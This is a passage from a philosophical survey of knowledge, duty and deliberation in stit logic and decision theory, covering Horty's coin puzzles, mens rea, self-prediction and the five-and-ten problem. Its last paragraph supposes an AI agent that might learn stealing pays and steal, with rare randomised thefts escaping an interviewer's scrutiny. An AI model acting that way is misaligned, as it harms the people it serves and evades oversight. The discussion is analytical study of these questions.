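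The derivations of two earlier results use positive introspection, so if Williamson is right, those results also need a further assumption. The first is that an agent who knows only what is settled must have moment-determinate knowledge. The second is Broersen's theorem that an agent's knowledge of what it brings about becomes settled at the next moment. The argument for choice-dependent knowledge does not use positive introspection and relies only on what Sisyphus knows at noon.

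## What an agent ought to do and what it can be blamed for

It would be harsh to blame a bettor who can't see the coin for naming the wrong side, even though another choice would have won. Whether he had a duty to win depends on whether what an agent knows affects its duties, so the question involves the dispute about K. That dispute also affects blame, because people judge someone who does harm knowingly more severely than someone who does it unknowingly.

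### Duty as the best available option

Horty set out stit theory's standard account of duty in a 2001 book. The account assigns each history a numerical value and compares an agent's options separately for each combination of choices the other agents may be making. One option is at least as good as a second if, in every such case, each history the first leaves open is at least as valuable as each history the second leaves open. The first is better if, in addition, the second is not at least as good as the first. An option is optimal if no other option is better. An agent with finitely many options ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙φ, when every optimal option guarantees φ.

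Ramírez Abarca shows why the cases matter with an example of two gamblers, Nikolai and Dolokhov, who each lay a kopeck on a table at the same time, heads or tails up. The house pays 10 roubles if both lay heads, 5 if only Nikolai does, 9 if only Dolokhov does, and 4 if neither does. Nikolai ought to lay heads, because it pays one rouble more than tails whatever Dolokhov does. Without dividing the comparison into cases by what Dolokhov does, neither option would be better, since heads might pay only 5 and tails might pay 9.

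Horty wanted to avoid implying that people ought to gamble merely because they might win. Suppose someone can keep five roubles or bet them on an open outcome that will leave him with ten or nothing. An older analysis looked only at the best histories. In the best history he gambles and wins, so that analysis implied that he ought to gamble. On Horty's account, neither option is better than the other, and he has no duty to choose either.

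### Three puzzles about a hidden coin

This caution disappears when the outcome is already settled but the agent doesn't know it. Horty published three puzzles about such cases in 2019. They use the hidden game, except that the bettor may now decline to bet. In the table, the first number is his payoff if the coin is heads up, and the second is his payoff if it is tails up.

| Option | First puzzle | Second puzzle | Third puzzle |
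|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Decline | 5 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

In the first puzzle, if the coin is heads up, the agent's only optimal option is to bet on heads, and if it is tails up, his only optimal option is to bet on tails. He ought to gamble at both moments, so he knows that he ought to gamble, even though he may end up with nothing when he could have had 5 for certain.

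In the second puzzle, a sensible person would decline, because declining pays as much as the right bet and cannot go wrong. But whichever way the coin lies, the right bet is also optimal, so he has no duty to decline. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) uses a simpler version in which he may only bet on heads or decline. He ought to decline if the coin is tails up, but has no duty to if it is heads up, because both options then pay 10. Since he cannot tell which way the coin lies, he doesn't know that he ought to decline even when it is tails up.

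In the third puzzle, the agent ought to win, because the one optimal option at each moment wins. He knows that he ought to win, but whatever he chose, he would not know that his choice wins. His duty satisfies the principle that "ought" implies "can" if "can" means only that one of his options would succeed, but not if it means that he is able to succeed knowingly.

### Horty's solution

Horty's solution is to rank action types. One type is at least as good as a second if, at every moment the agent cannot rule out, each history the first may lead to is at least as valuable as each history the second may lead to. The agent has an epistemic duty to see to it that φ when every optimal type guarantees φ at all of those moments.

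This means comparing whole rows of the table. In the first puzzle, no row is at least as good as another in both positions of the coin, so all three types are optimal. Since declining is one of them, the agent has no epistemic duty to gamble. In the second, declining is at least as good as either bet in both positions and better in one, so it is the only optimal type. He therefore has an epistemic duty to decline, and he knows that he does. In the third, each bet is better than declining, but neither bet is better than the other. He ought to bet, since he has nothing to lose, but he has no epistemic duty to win, because either bet may lose.

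### Objective and subjective duties

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep Horty's original ⊙ for objective duty and add ⊙ₛ for subjective duty, without using action types. For each of the agent's options, they look at every moment the agent cannot rule out and collect the histories there that it cannot distinguish from those in which it takes that option. These sets of histories are the option's epistemic clusters, and options are ranked by comparing their clusters. A subjective duty is whatever is true throughout the clusters of every optimal option.

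In the puzzles, ~ links each option when the coin is heads up to the same option when it is tails up. In the simpler second puzzle, the clusters for betting on heads therefore contain one history worth 10 and one worth nothing, while the clusters for declining contain two histories worth 10. Declining is the only subjectively optimal option, so the agent subjectively ought to decline, and he knows this whether the coin is heads up or tails up. If it is heads up, he has this subjective duty but no objective duty to decline.

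The third puzzle shows the reverse. He objectively ought to win, but he has no subjective duty to, because each bet loses in some cluster. Their 2019 paper also lists declining as subjectively optimal here, but by their own definition either bet is better than declining, as Ramírez Abarca later says.

These results depend on letting K vary with the choice. If ~ linked all the indices at each moment, all the agent's options would have the same clusters, so none could be subjectively better than another. Even a bettor who could see the coin would have no subjective duty to name the right side. Someone who keeps K moment-determinate therefore needs action types, or a substitute for them, to define a duty that reflects what the agent knows.

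Although the definition uses choice-dependent knowledge, the duty itself does not depend on the choice. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove two principles about it:

- ⊙ₛφ → K□⊙ₛφ. If an agent has a subjective duty, it knows that this is settled.
- ⊙ₛφ → ◇Kφ. If an agent has a subjective duty, it has a choice by which it would know that it was fulfilling it.

The first principle holds because the ranking uses what the agent would know under each option, whichever one it actually takes. The bettor therefore can't escape a duty by making a choice that leaves him unaware of it. Both principles rely on two restrictions on ~: the own-action condition and uniformity of historical possibility (◇Kφ → K◇φ).

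The two solutions agree on all three puzzles, and Ramírez Abarca proves that they agree in general for agents with finitely many options. The translation that removes action types turns Horty's epistemic duty into the subjective one, but only if the subjective ranking drops the division into cases. Horty's ranking of types lacks that division, so under it Nikolai has no epistemic duty to lay heads, although heads gives a better result whatever Dolokhov does. Under the subjective ranking, which includes the division, he does have a duty to lay heads, and this is a point in its favour.

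The authors also have a practical reason to avoid types. They want theorem-proving software to be able to test whether an artificial agent's behaviour is ethical, which requires a logic with usable axioms. They provide axioms, but prove them complete only for models that may assign each history two values, one for each kind of duty. They admit that this device has no philosophical basis.

### When no option dominates

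Neither solution adequately addresses the first puzzle, which has the same structure as a well-known problem from an unpublished paper by Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They can block one shaft, which saves all ten if they choose correctly and none if they don't, or block neither, which saves nine.

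Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft with the miners in it. Subjectively, none of their three options is better than another, because blocking a given shaft would save one more miner than leaving both open if the miners were there. They therefore have no subjective duty to block a shaft and none to leave both open, though most people think they ought to block neither.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third kind of duty, based on what the agent believes. The agent ought to bring about whatever results from every option with the highest expected value, given the probabilities it assigns. If the rescuers think the two shafts equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so they ought to block neither. In Horty's first puzzle, each option is worth 5 on average to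 a bettor who thinks heads and tails equally likely, so he may choose any of them.

### Grades of guilty mind

Ramírez Abarca adopts three kinds of responsibility from Broersen. An agent is causally responsible for what it physically brings about, informationally responsible for what it brings about knowingly, and motivationally responsible for what it brings about knowingly and intentionally.

Criminal lawyers make similar distinctions under the heading of mens rea, or guilty mind. Broersen's paper on mens rea treats its grades as violations of different obligations. Let P be "the guest is poisoned". Under strict liability, a host violates his obligation if [i stit]P is true, whether or not he knows that he is poisoning the guest. An obligation not to poison anyone knowingly is narrower, and he violates it only if K[i stit]P is true.

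Suppose two hosts each have a jar of sugar on the left and a jar of poison on the right. Both know which jar is which, and both take a spoonful from the right-hand jar for a guest's tea. The first is paying attention, but the second is deep in conversation and doesn't notice which jar he is using. Each could have taken the sugar, so two histories pass through each host's moment of choice, one in which he takes sugar and one in which he takes poison. A relation that reflects what each host knows of his own action separates these histories for the attentive host but links them for the distracted one.

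| Formula, when the host takes the poison | Attentive host | Distracted host |
|---|---|---|
| K[i stit]P, with K moment-determinate | false | false |
| [i kstit]P, with the types "use the left jar" and "use the right jar" | true | true |
| K[i stit]P, with K allowed to vary with the choice | true | false |

If K is moment-determinate, neither host poisons his guest knowingly, because K covers only information that would be the same if he took the sugar. Both hosts had the same information beforehand, so K cannot distinguish them. It can distinguish the two versions of Luther in the bomb story, because the traitor knew something before he cut the wire that the honest Luther did not. Kstit doesn't distinguish the hosts either, since it assumes that everyone knows which type of action they are performing. As with the absent-minded typist, adding a moment at which the jars are swapped would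 turn the inattentive host's inattention into ignorance of which jar holds the poison.

A defender of moment-determinate knowledge could say that the hosts differ in what they intend. But the attentive host may have nothing against his guest and only want to see whether the poison dissolves in tea. He would still be poisoning the guest knowingly, and the law treats knowledge and purpose as separate grades of culpability.

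The separation is also a problem for Ramírez Abarca's definition of motivational responsibility, which requires knowledge as well as intention. Suppose a sniper fires from so far away that she will probably miss, but she hits and kills her target. She meant to kill him, although she didn't know that she would. In stit theory, her choice did not guarantee his death, so [i stit] is already too strong to express her part in it.

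### Not noticing what one is doing

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that an agent should be excused for failing a duty if it lacked the knowledge to fulfil it. Doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but they have an excuse if they don't know how. In the formal theory, such doctors have the objective duty but not the subjective one.

The same reasoning excuses the distracted host entirely. Since ~ links his two options, he cannot knowingly spare the guest by choosing either one, so he has no subjective duty to do so. This is much too lenient, because he need only look at the jars, whereas the doctors may have no way of finding out what to do in time.

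Adding looking to his options can correct this. Let h3 be a history on which he looks and takes the sugar, and let ~ link it only to itself. Let a history be worth 1 if the guest is safe and 0 if not. Looking leads to a history worth 1, while reaching without looking could, for all he knows, lead to one worth 0 or 1. Looking is then the only subjectively optimal option, so he subjectively ought to spare the guest. If he takes the poison without looking, he fails in this duty without knowingly poisoning anyone, which is close to what lawyers call negligence.

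But lawyers distinguish negligence, in which someone fails to notice a risk, from recklessness, in which someone notices it and goes ahead. The S5 principles make this distinction hard to express. The host doesn't know that the guest will be safe, so by negative introspection he knows that he doesn't know it. He also knows that he has a subjective duty to spare the guest. He therefore resembles a reckless person more than a negligent one.

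Considering what an agent believes, as well as what she knows, helps determine what she can be blamed for. In an example from the 2021 paper by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, an anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the last eight hours. A patient had a full meal an hour before admission, but his chart is wrong, and the anaesthesiologist gives him the drug and kills him. She does not know that his stomach is empty, but she fully believes it is, which in their logic means she gives it probability 1. She is causally responsible for his death, but they think she should not be held culpable.

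Their verdict depends on her belief being justified. If the chart had been correct and she had misread it, she could have assigned the same probabilities, but many people would blame her. To distinguish the excusable mistake from the negligent one, the theory would also have to represent how she formed her beliefs.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

If K is an S5 operator, someone who knowingly poisons a guest also knows that he is doing so knowingly, because K[i stit]P implies KK[i stit]P. The combined operator K[i stit] can fail to iterate, as the example of the cord showed, but this doesn't affect his guilt, because he can poison someone knowingly without having knowingly brought about his own knowledge.

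The harder case arises if Williamson is right that K itself can fail to iterate. Suppose that ten or more drops of a poison are lethal, and that a host can judge the number of drops in a cup by eye to within one. He serves a cup that contains eleven. He can tell that it contains ten, eleven or twelve, so he knows that serving it will kill. But if it had contained ten, he could not have ruled out nine and would not have known this. Since he cannot rule out ten, he kills knowingly but does not know that he is killing knowingly.

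This does not seem to excuse him. He knew that the guest would die, and that knowledge alone gave him a reason not to serve the cup. If guilt also required him to know that he knew, he would be guilty with twelve drops but not with eleven. A third level of knowledge would require thirteen drops, and so on, so if guilt required every level, he would not be guilty however full the cup was. His uncertainty may affect what he can honestly confess to, since he could sincerely say that he wasn't sure he knew.

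The failure extends to subjective duties, because the proof that agents know their subjective duties uses the transitivity of ~. Suppose the host can also pour the drink away. Let pouring it away be worth 1, serving a harmless drink 2, and serving a lethal one 0. With eleven drops in the cup, pouring it away is better at every moment he cannot rule out, so he subjectively ought to do that. With ten, he could not rule out that the drink was harmless, so he would have no such duty. Since he cannot rule out ten drops when there are eleven, he then has a subjective duty without knowing it. If he serves the drink anyway, he can truthfully say that he didn't know he was violating a subjective duty, but he knew that the drink would kill.

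## Deliberating when one knows what one will do

A host deciding whether to serve a drink or pour it away has to consider what each choice would lead to. This is puzzling if he already knows he will serve it, because he then serves it at every index he cannot rule out. None of those indices shows what would happen if he poured it away.

Ordinary logic does not help, because logicians usually read "if A then B" as the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose the host doesn't pour the drink away at any index he can't rule out. Then he knows "if I pour it away, everyone will live", but in the same sense he also knows "if I pour it away, everyone will die". Conditional probability has a similar problem. The probability of an outcome given that he pours the drink away is normally the probability of both together, divided by the probability that he pours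 it away. If he is certain that he won't, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Stalnaker (2016), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, holds that deliberation requires reasoning about situations the agent knows will never happen. The difficulty is to say what the agent should assume about them.

### Players who know their own actions

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) describes games with a set of states, each specifying everything that any player might be unsure of, including what every player does. Each player's information divides the states into cells, and a player knows whatever is true at every state in the cell that contains the actual state. Aumann assumes that players know which action they are choosing, so a player does the same thing at every state in a given cell. A state is therefore more like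 a label for one way the game could go than a moment in time, and what players know varies with what they choose.

A player is rational in Aumann's sense if no other action would have had a higher expected payoff, given the player's information. The player takes the same action at every state consistent with that information, so none of these states gives the payoff of a different action. Aumann therefore calculates that payoff from the rules of the game, keeping the other players' actions at each state fixed and replacing only the player's own.

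One of his examples is a version of chicken, in which two drivers each give way or drive on. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both drive on, neither gets anything. A chance device selects one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver gives way, each with probability 1/3, and each driver sees only his own instruction.

Suppose a driver sees "give way". The other driver is then equally likely to give way or drive on, so giving way is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, driving on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, and he does best to follow the instruction. Suppose instead that he judges driving on by what he knows at the states where he drives on. At those states his instruction was "drive on" and the other driver always gives way, so driving on seems worth 7. If he drove on for that reason after seeing "give way", he would crash half the time.

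Aumann anticipates the worry that players in his model use their own choices as evidence about what others will do. He answers that a player relies on the information that led to the choice, not on the choice itself. In the example, the instruction is evidence about the other driver, and disobeying it would not change that evidence. He also argues that players remain free even though the states include their actions, since the states represent the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose.

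### Hypothetical knowledge

Aumann's method works when everyone acts at once, because the rules give a payoff for every combination of actions. If one player moves after another, the value of an action the first player does not take depends on how the second would have responded. Game theorists usually handle this by assigning each player a strategy, which specifies a move for every position the player might reach.

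In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1993) objects that these models do not explain what a strategy means at positions the players never reach. In a game he takes from Aumann, Alice can stop, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or let Bob choose between 1 each and 3 each. Suppose a model has a single state, in which Alice stops. "If Bob gets to move, he will choose 1 each" and "if Bob gets to move, he will choose 3 each" are both true there as material conditionals. But Alice is right to stop only if Bob would have chosen 1 each. The standard model stipulates Bob's strategy, and nothing that anyone does or knows in the state explains it.

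Samet adds an operator for what a player would have known if some hypothesis H had been true. A function takes the player's actual cell and H, and returns the cell the player would have been in. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- H is true at one or more states in the new cell.
- If H is already true somewhere in the actual cell, the function returns the actual cell.

When Alice stops, she knows she is stopping. If, on the hypothesis that she lets Bob move, the function takes her to a cell where he chooses 3 each, she thinks she would have got 3, so stopping was irrational. If it takes her to a cell where he chooses 1 each, stopping was rational. In general, Samet counts a move as irrational if, for some number x, the player knows it yields less than x but thinks that after a different move she would have known she was getting at least x.

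Halpern (1999) showed in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning* that standard operators for counterfactuals and knowledge can express this operator. Samet had thought that it could not be reduced to standard logics of knowledge and conditionals.

Stalnaker gives a construction that keeps a player's information about the others fixed. For every world in a model and every combination of strategies, it adds a world in which the players use that combination. In the added worlds, each player knows his own strategy but has the same beliefs about everyone else's strategies as in the original world. This gives Alice a world in which she lets Bob move and her beliefs about Bob are unchanged.

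### Ruled out by the agent but still open

In a partition model, the states where the agent acts differently lie outside its cell, along with every other state it can rule out. The model therefore doesn't distinguish an action the agent could take but won't from one it can't take. Branching time makes this distinction with the operators K and ◇. Let B again be "he bets on heads". A bettor who knows he is betting on tails can satisfy K¬B ∧ ◇B, because he bets on tails at every index he can't rule out but on heads in another history through the same moment.

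We can also use the tree to evaluate the bet he isn't placing. We start at the actual index and follow ~ to each index he cannot rule out. Then, at the moment of each of these indices, we move to a history on which he bets on heads. This changes his action but keeps his information.

Taking the two steps in the opposite order can give a different result. If we first move to a history that passes through the actual moment and on which he bets on heads, and then follow ~, we find what he would know if he were betting on heads. Both orders lead to the same moments if knowledge satisfies uniformity of historical possibility (◇Kφ → K◇φ), because the moments the agent cannot rule out are then the same whichever option he takes. If the condition fails, choosing an option can give the agent information about where he is in the tree.

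### A bet on a coin that probably lies heads up

Suppose a hidden coin is heads up with probability 0.7. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The bettor in fact bets on tails and knows that he is doing so, but he doesn't know which side is up. As in the earlier coin games, m1 is the moment of the bet if the coin is heads up, and m2 is the moment if it is tails up.

His ex ante information, which he has whichever way he bets, gives m1 a probability of 0.7 and m2 0.3. Betting on tails pays nothing at m1 and 10 at m2, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. To evaluate betting on heads, we keep the same probabilities but use the history at each moment on which he bets on heads. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. He should have bet on heads, and he can work this out even while knowing that he is betting on tails.

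Now change the relation ~ so that he would know how the coin lies if he bet on heads, but still does not know it when he bets on tails. If we judge each bet by what he would know on placing it, the result depends on the coin:

| How the coin lies | Tails, judged by what he knows when betting on tails | Heads, judged by what he would know when betting on heads | Heads, judged by his ex ante information |
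|---|---|---|---|
| Heads up | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Tails up | 3 | 0 | 7 |

If the coin is tails up, this comparison favours tails by 3 to 0. He can't use that result, because he doesn't know the coin is tails up. On the information he has, heads is the better bet. The comparison evaluates one bet with information he has and the other with information he would get too late to act on. Averaging the two possible values of betting on heads, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, gives 7 again.

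Samet's test for irrationality can go wrong in the same way. His games contain no hidden coins, but suppose we apply the test to a bettor who may also decline and receive 8 for certain. Declining is the best option, since betting on heads is worth only 7. But Samet's two conditions allow the function to take him from declining to a cell where he bets on heads and knows that the coin is heads up. When he declines, he knows he is getting less than 10 and thinks that if he had bet on heads, he would have known he was getting 10. The test therefore counts declining as irrational. To avoid this result, the function must also preserve what he knows about the coin.

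### Whether one can predict one's own choice while deliberating

Some philosophers think that nobody can deliberate about a choice while predicting it, in which case the bettor could know how he is betting only after he had stopped deliberating. Levi (2007) claims in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that, while choosing, an agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything the agent fully believes, and should not assign a probability to any of its options. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities play no part in decisions. People choose the act they like most, however likely they think they are to choose it, so neither their choices nor their preferences reveal these probabilities.

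Levi supports his view with an argument about betting. Suppose the bettor, who values betting on heads at 7 and betting on tails at 3, can also buy a ticket at price p that pays 1 if he bets on heads.

| | Without the ticket | With the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 7 | 8 − p |
| Bet on tails | 3 | 3 − p |

For any price below 1, he does best to buy the ticket and bet on heads, so he should pay up to the full value of the prize, a betting rate of 1. If his betting rate is also his probability, he is certain that he will bet on heads. Levi's first claim then implies that betting on tails is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every option that is worse than another, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their options.

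According to Levi, Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that an agent who doubts whether he will bet on heads even after buying the ticket may be wary of paying for the ticket. He argued that being prepared to buy the ticket and bet on heads doesn't imply being prepared to buy the ticket alone. Levi answers that buying the ticket and betting on heads is, by hypothesis, a single option, and that an agent must believe he can carry out any option he chooses. If the agent doubts this, the bet is not fully under his control, and the argument is not about such cases.

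This reply saves the calculation but makes it harder to treat the betting rate as a probability. Suppose the prize is 10 instead of 1. The bettor will still pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays if he bets on heads, so his rate for heads is 1. If he pays p for a ticket that pays 10 if he bets on tails, betting on tails is worth 13 − p. This is more than 7 as long as p is below 6, so his rate for tails is 0.6. The two rates add up to 1.6, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive acts can't add up to more than 1. With small prizes the rates are 1 and 0, but they still reflect which act he prefers rather than how likely he thinks he is to do it.

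In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects equating probabilities with betting rates for a similar reason. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Levi had already said, in answering Rabinowicz, that his own argument holds only if probabilities are equated with betting rates. Levi allows that agents can have probabilities for their options without contradicting themselves, but considers these probabilities useless for deliberation if they do not help determine bets or expected values.

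Hájek also finds gaps in the argument that do not involve betting. A rational agent need not be certain of acting rationally, and the bettor who chooses tails would be wrong to be certain of it. Even someone who is sure of choosing the best option may still have to work out which one that is. And if two wines are equally good and a diner tosses a fair coin to decide, she should give ordering each one a probability of one half. Hájek's most important objection is that an option can be available to an agent who is certain she will not choose it. A diner who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white. This is the combination of K¬B and ◇B in the tree, so Levi's first claim does not follow from the fact that a deliberating agent must have more than one option.

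James Joyce took a similar position in 2002. According to Hájek, Joyce thought that an agent's own will gives it better evidence about what it will do than any observer has. This fits the view that people come to know what they will do by deciding, though they then know it only at the end of deliberation, when there may be nothing left to do but check the decision. Hájek adds that if agents could not assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating, they could not assign many other probabilities either. For example, if he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then while deciding whether to go, he could not assign a probability to her worrying.

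Vavova, replying to Hájek, instead describes the thesis as the claim that it is not rational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating about it. This version is much easier to defend in the coin example. The values 7 and 3 do not depend on how likely the bettor is to choose either side, so he can know that he is betting on tails as long as he does not use that knowledge to rank the bets.

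But some decisions seem to require such predictions. Suppose someone who predicts the bet correctly nine times out of ten places the coin with the opposite side up. If the bettor is sure he will bet on tails, he should think the coin is heads up with probability 0.9. If he holds that probability fixed, betting on heads is worth 9 and betting on tails is worth 1. If he is sure he will bet on heads, the values are reversed, so whichever bet he expects to place, the other looks better.

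Hájek describes work by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius that treats deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps adjusting the probabilities of its options in response to their expected values. In this example, the process can stop when the bettor gives each bet a probability of one half, since both are then worth 5. He would then finish deliberating without knowing how he was going to bet. Levi would not accept the example, because he denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

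*Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a related post from 2019, suggests that an observer cannot always predict what an agent who is free to choose will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation. For example, if someone resolves to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, any prediction he is told must be wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a programmed agent that can work out its own action from its code. The agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about the money. A second program, which represents the rest of the universe, pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent has the code of both programs.

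Before acting, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets y", where both conditionals are material. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none.

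Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof, or another one that favours the five, and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as a material conditional, even though the ten would have paid 10.
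3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this by reasoning about the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true if P has a proof, then it can prove P. So P has a proof.
5. The agent finds a proof that favours the five, and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true as a material conditional but false as a claim about what the agent would have got by taking the ten.

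Step 2 is the part of the problem that also arises for knowledge. An agent that knows it is taking the five also knows the material conditional that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. Like the diner who is certain of ordering red wine, the agent goes wrong only if it uses this conditional to compare its options.

Steps 3 and 4 use facts about proof to explain how the agent comes to take the five, and there is no corresponding argument for the operator K. If Löb's theorem held for K, then K(Kφ → φ) would imply Kφ. Under S5, an agent knows Kφ → φ for every sentence φ, so it would know every sentence, including the false ones. Knowing that one is betting on tails therefore does not cause one to bet on tails in the way the agent's proof causes it to take the five.

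Moving to another history through the same moment does not work here either. The agent's code determines what it does, so a tree of only what can really happen has no history on which the agent takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent must reason about what would follow from something logically impossible, which most accounts of counterfactuals do not cover.

The agent could search for a proof of any such sentence and then take whichever note the sentence favours. This works in this simple universe if the agent tries short proofs first, but in a universe whose behaviour is harder to work out, the shortest proof may again be spurious. Making the agent slightly uncertain of its action is not enough. In one example, an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can then assign probabilities to the outcomes of going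 right, but it expects those outcomes to include the consequences of being damaged, and these may be its only reason for going left.

They also consider forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict. The agent can then learn what each action leads to, but only when it takes the action unpredictably. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A theft committed only as a rare random trial might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might dismiss it as an anomaly. If the agent concluded that stealing benefits it and began to steal deliberately, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.
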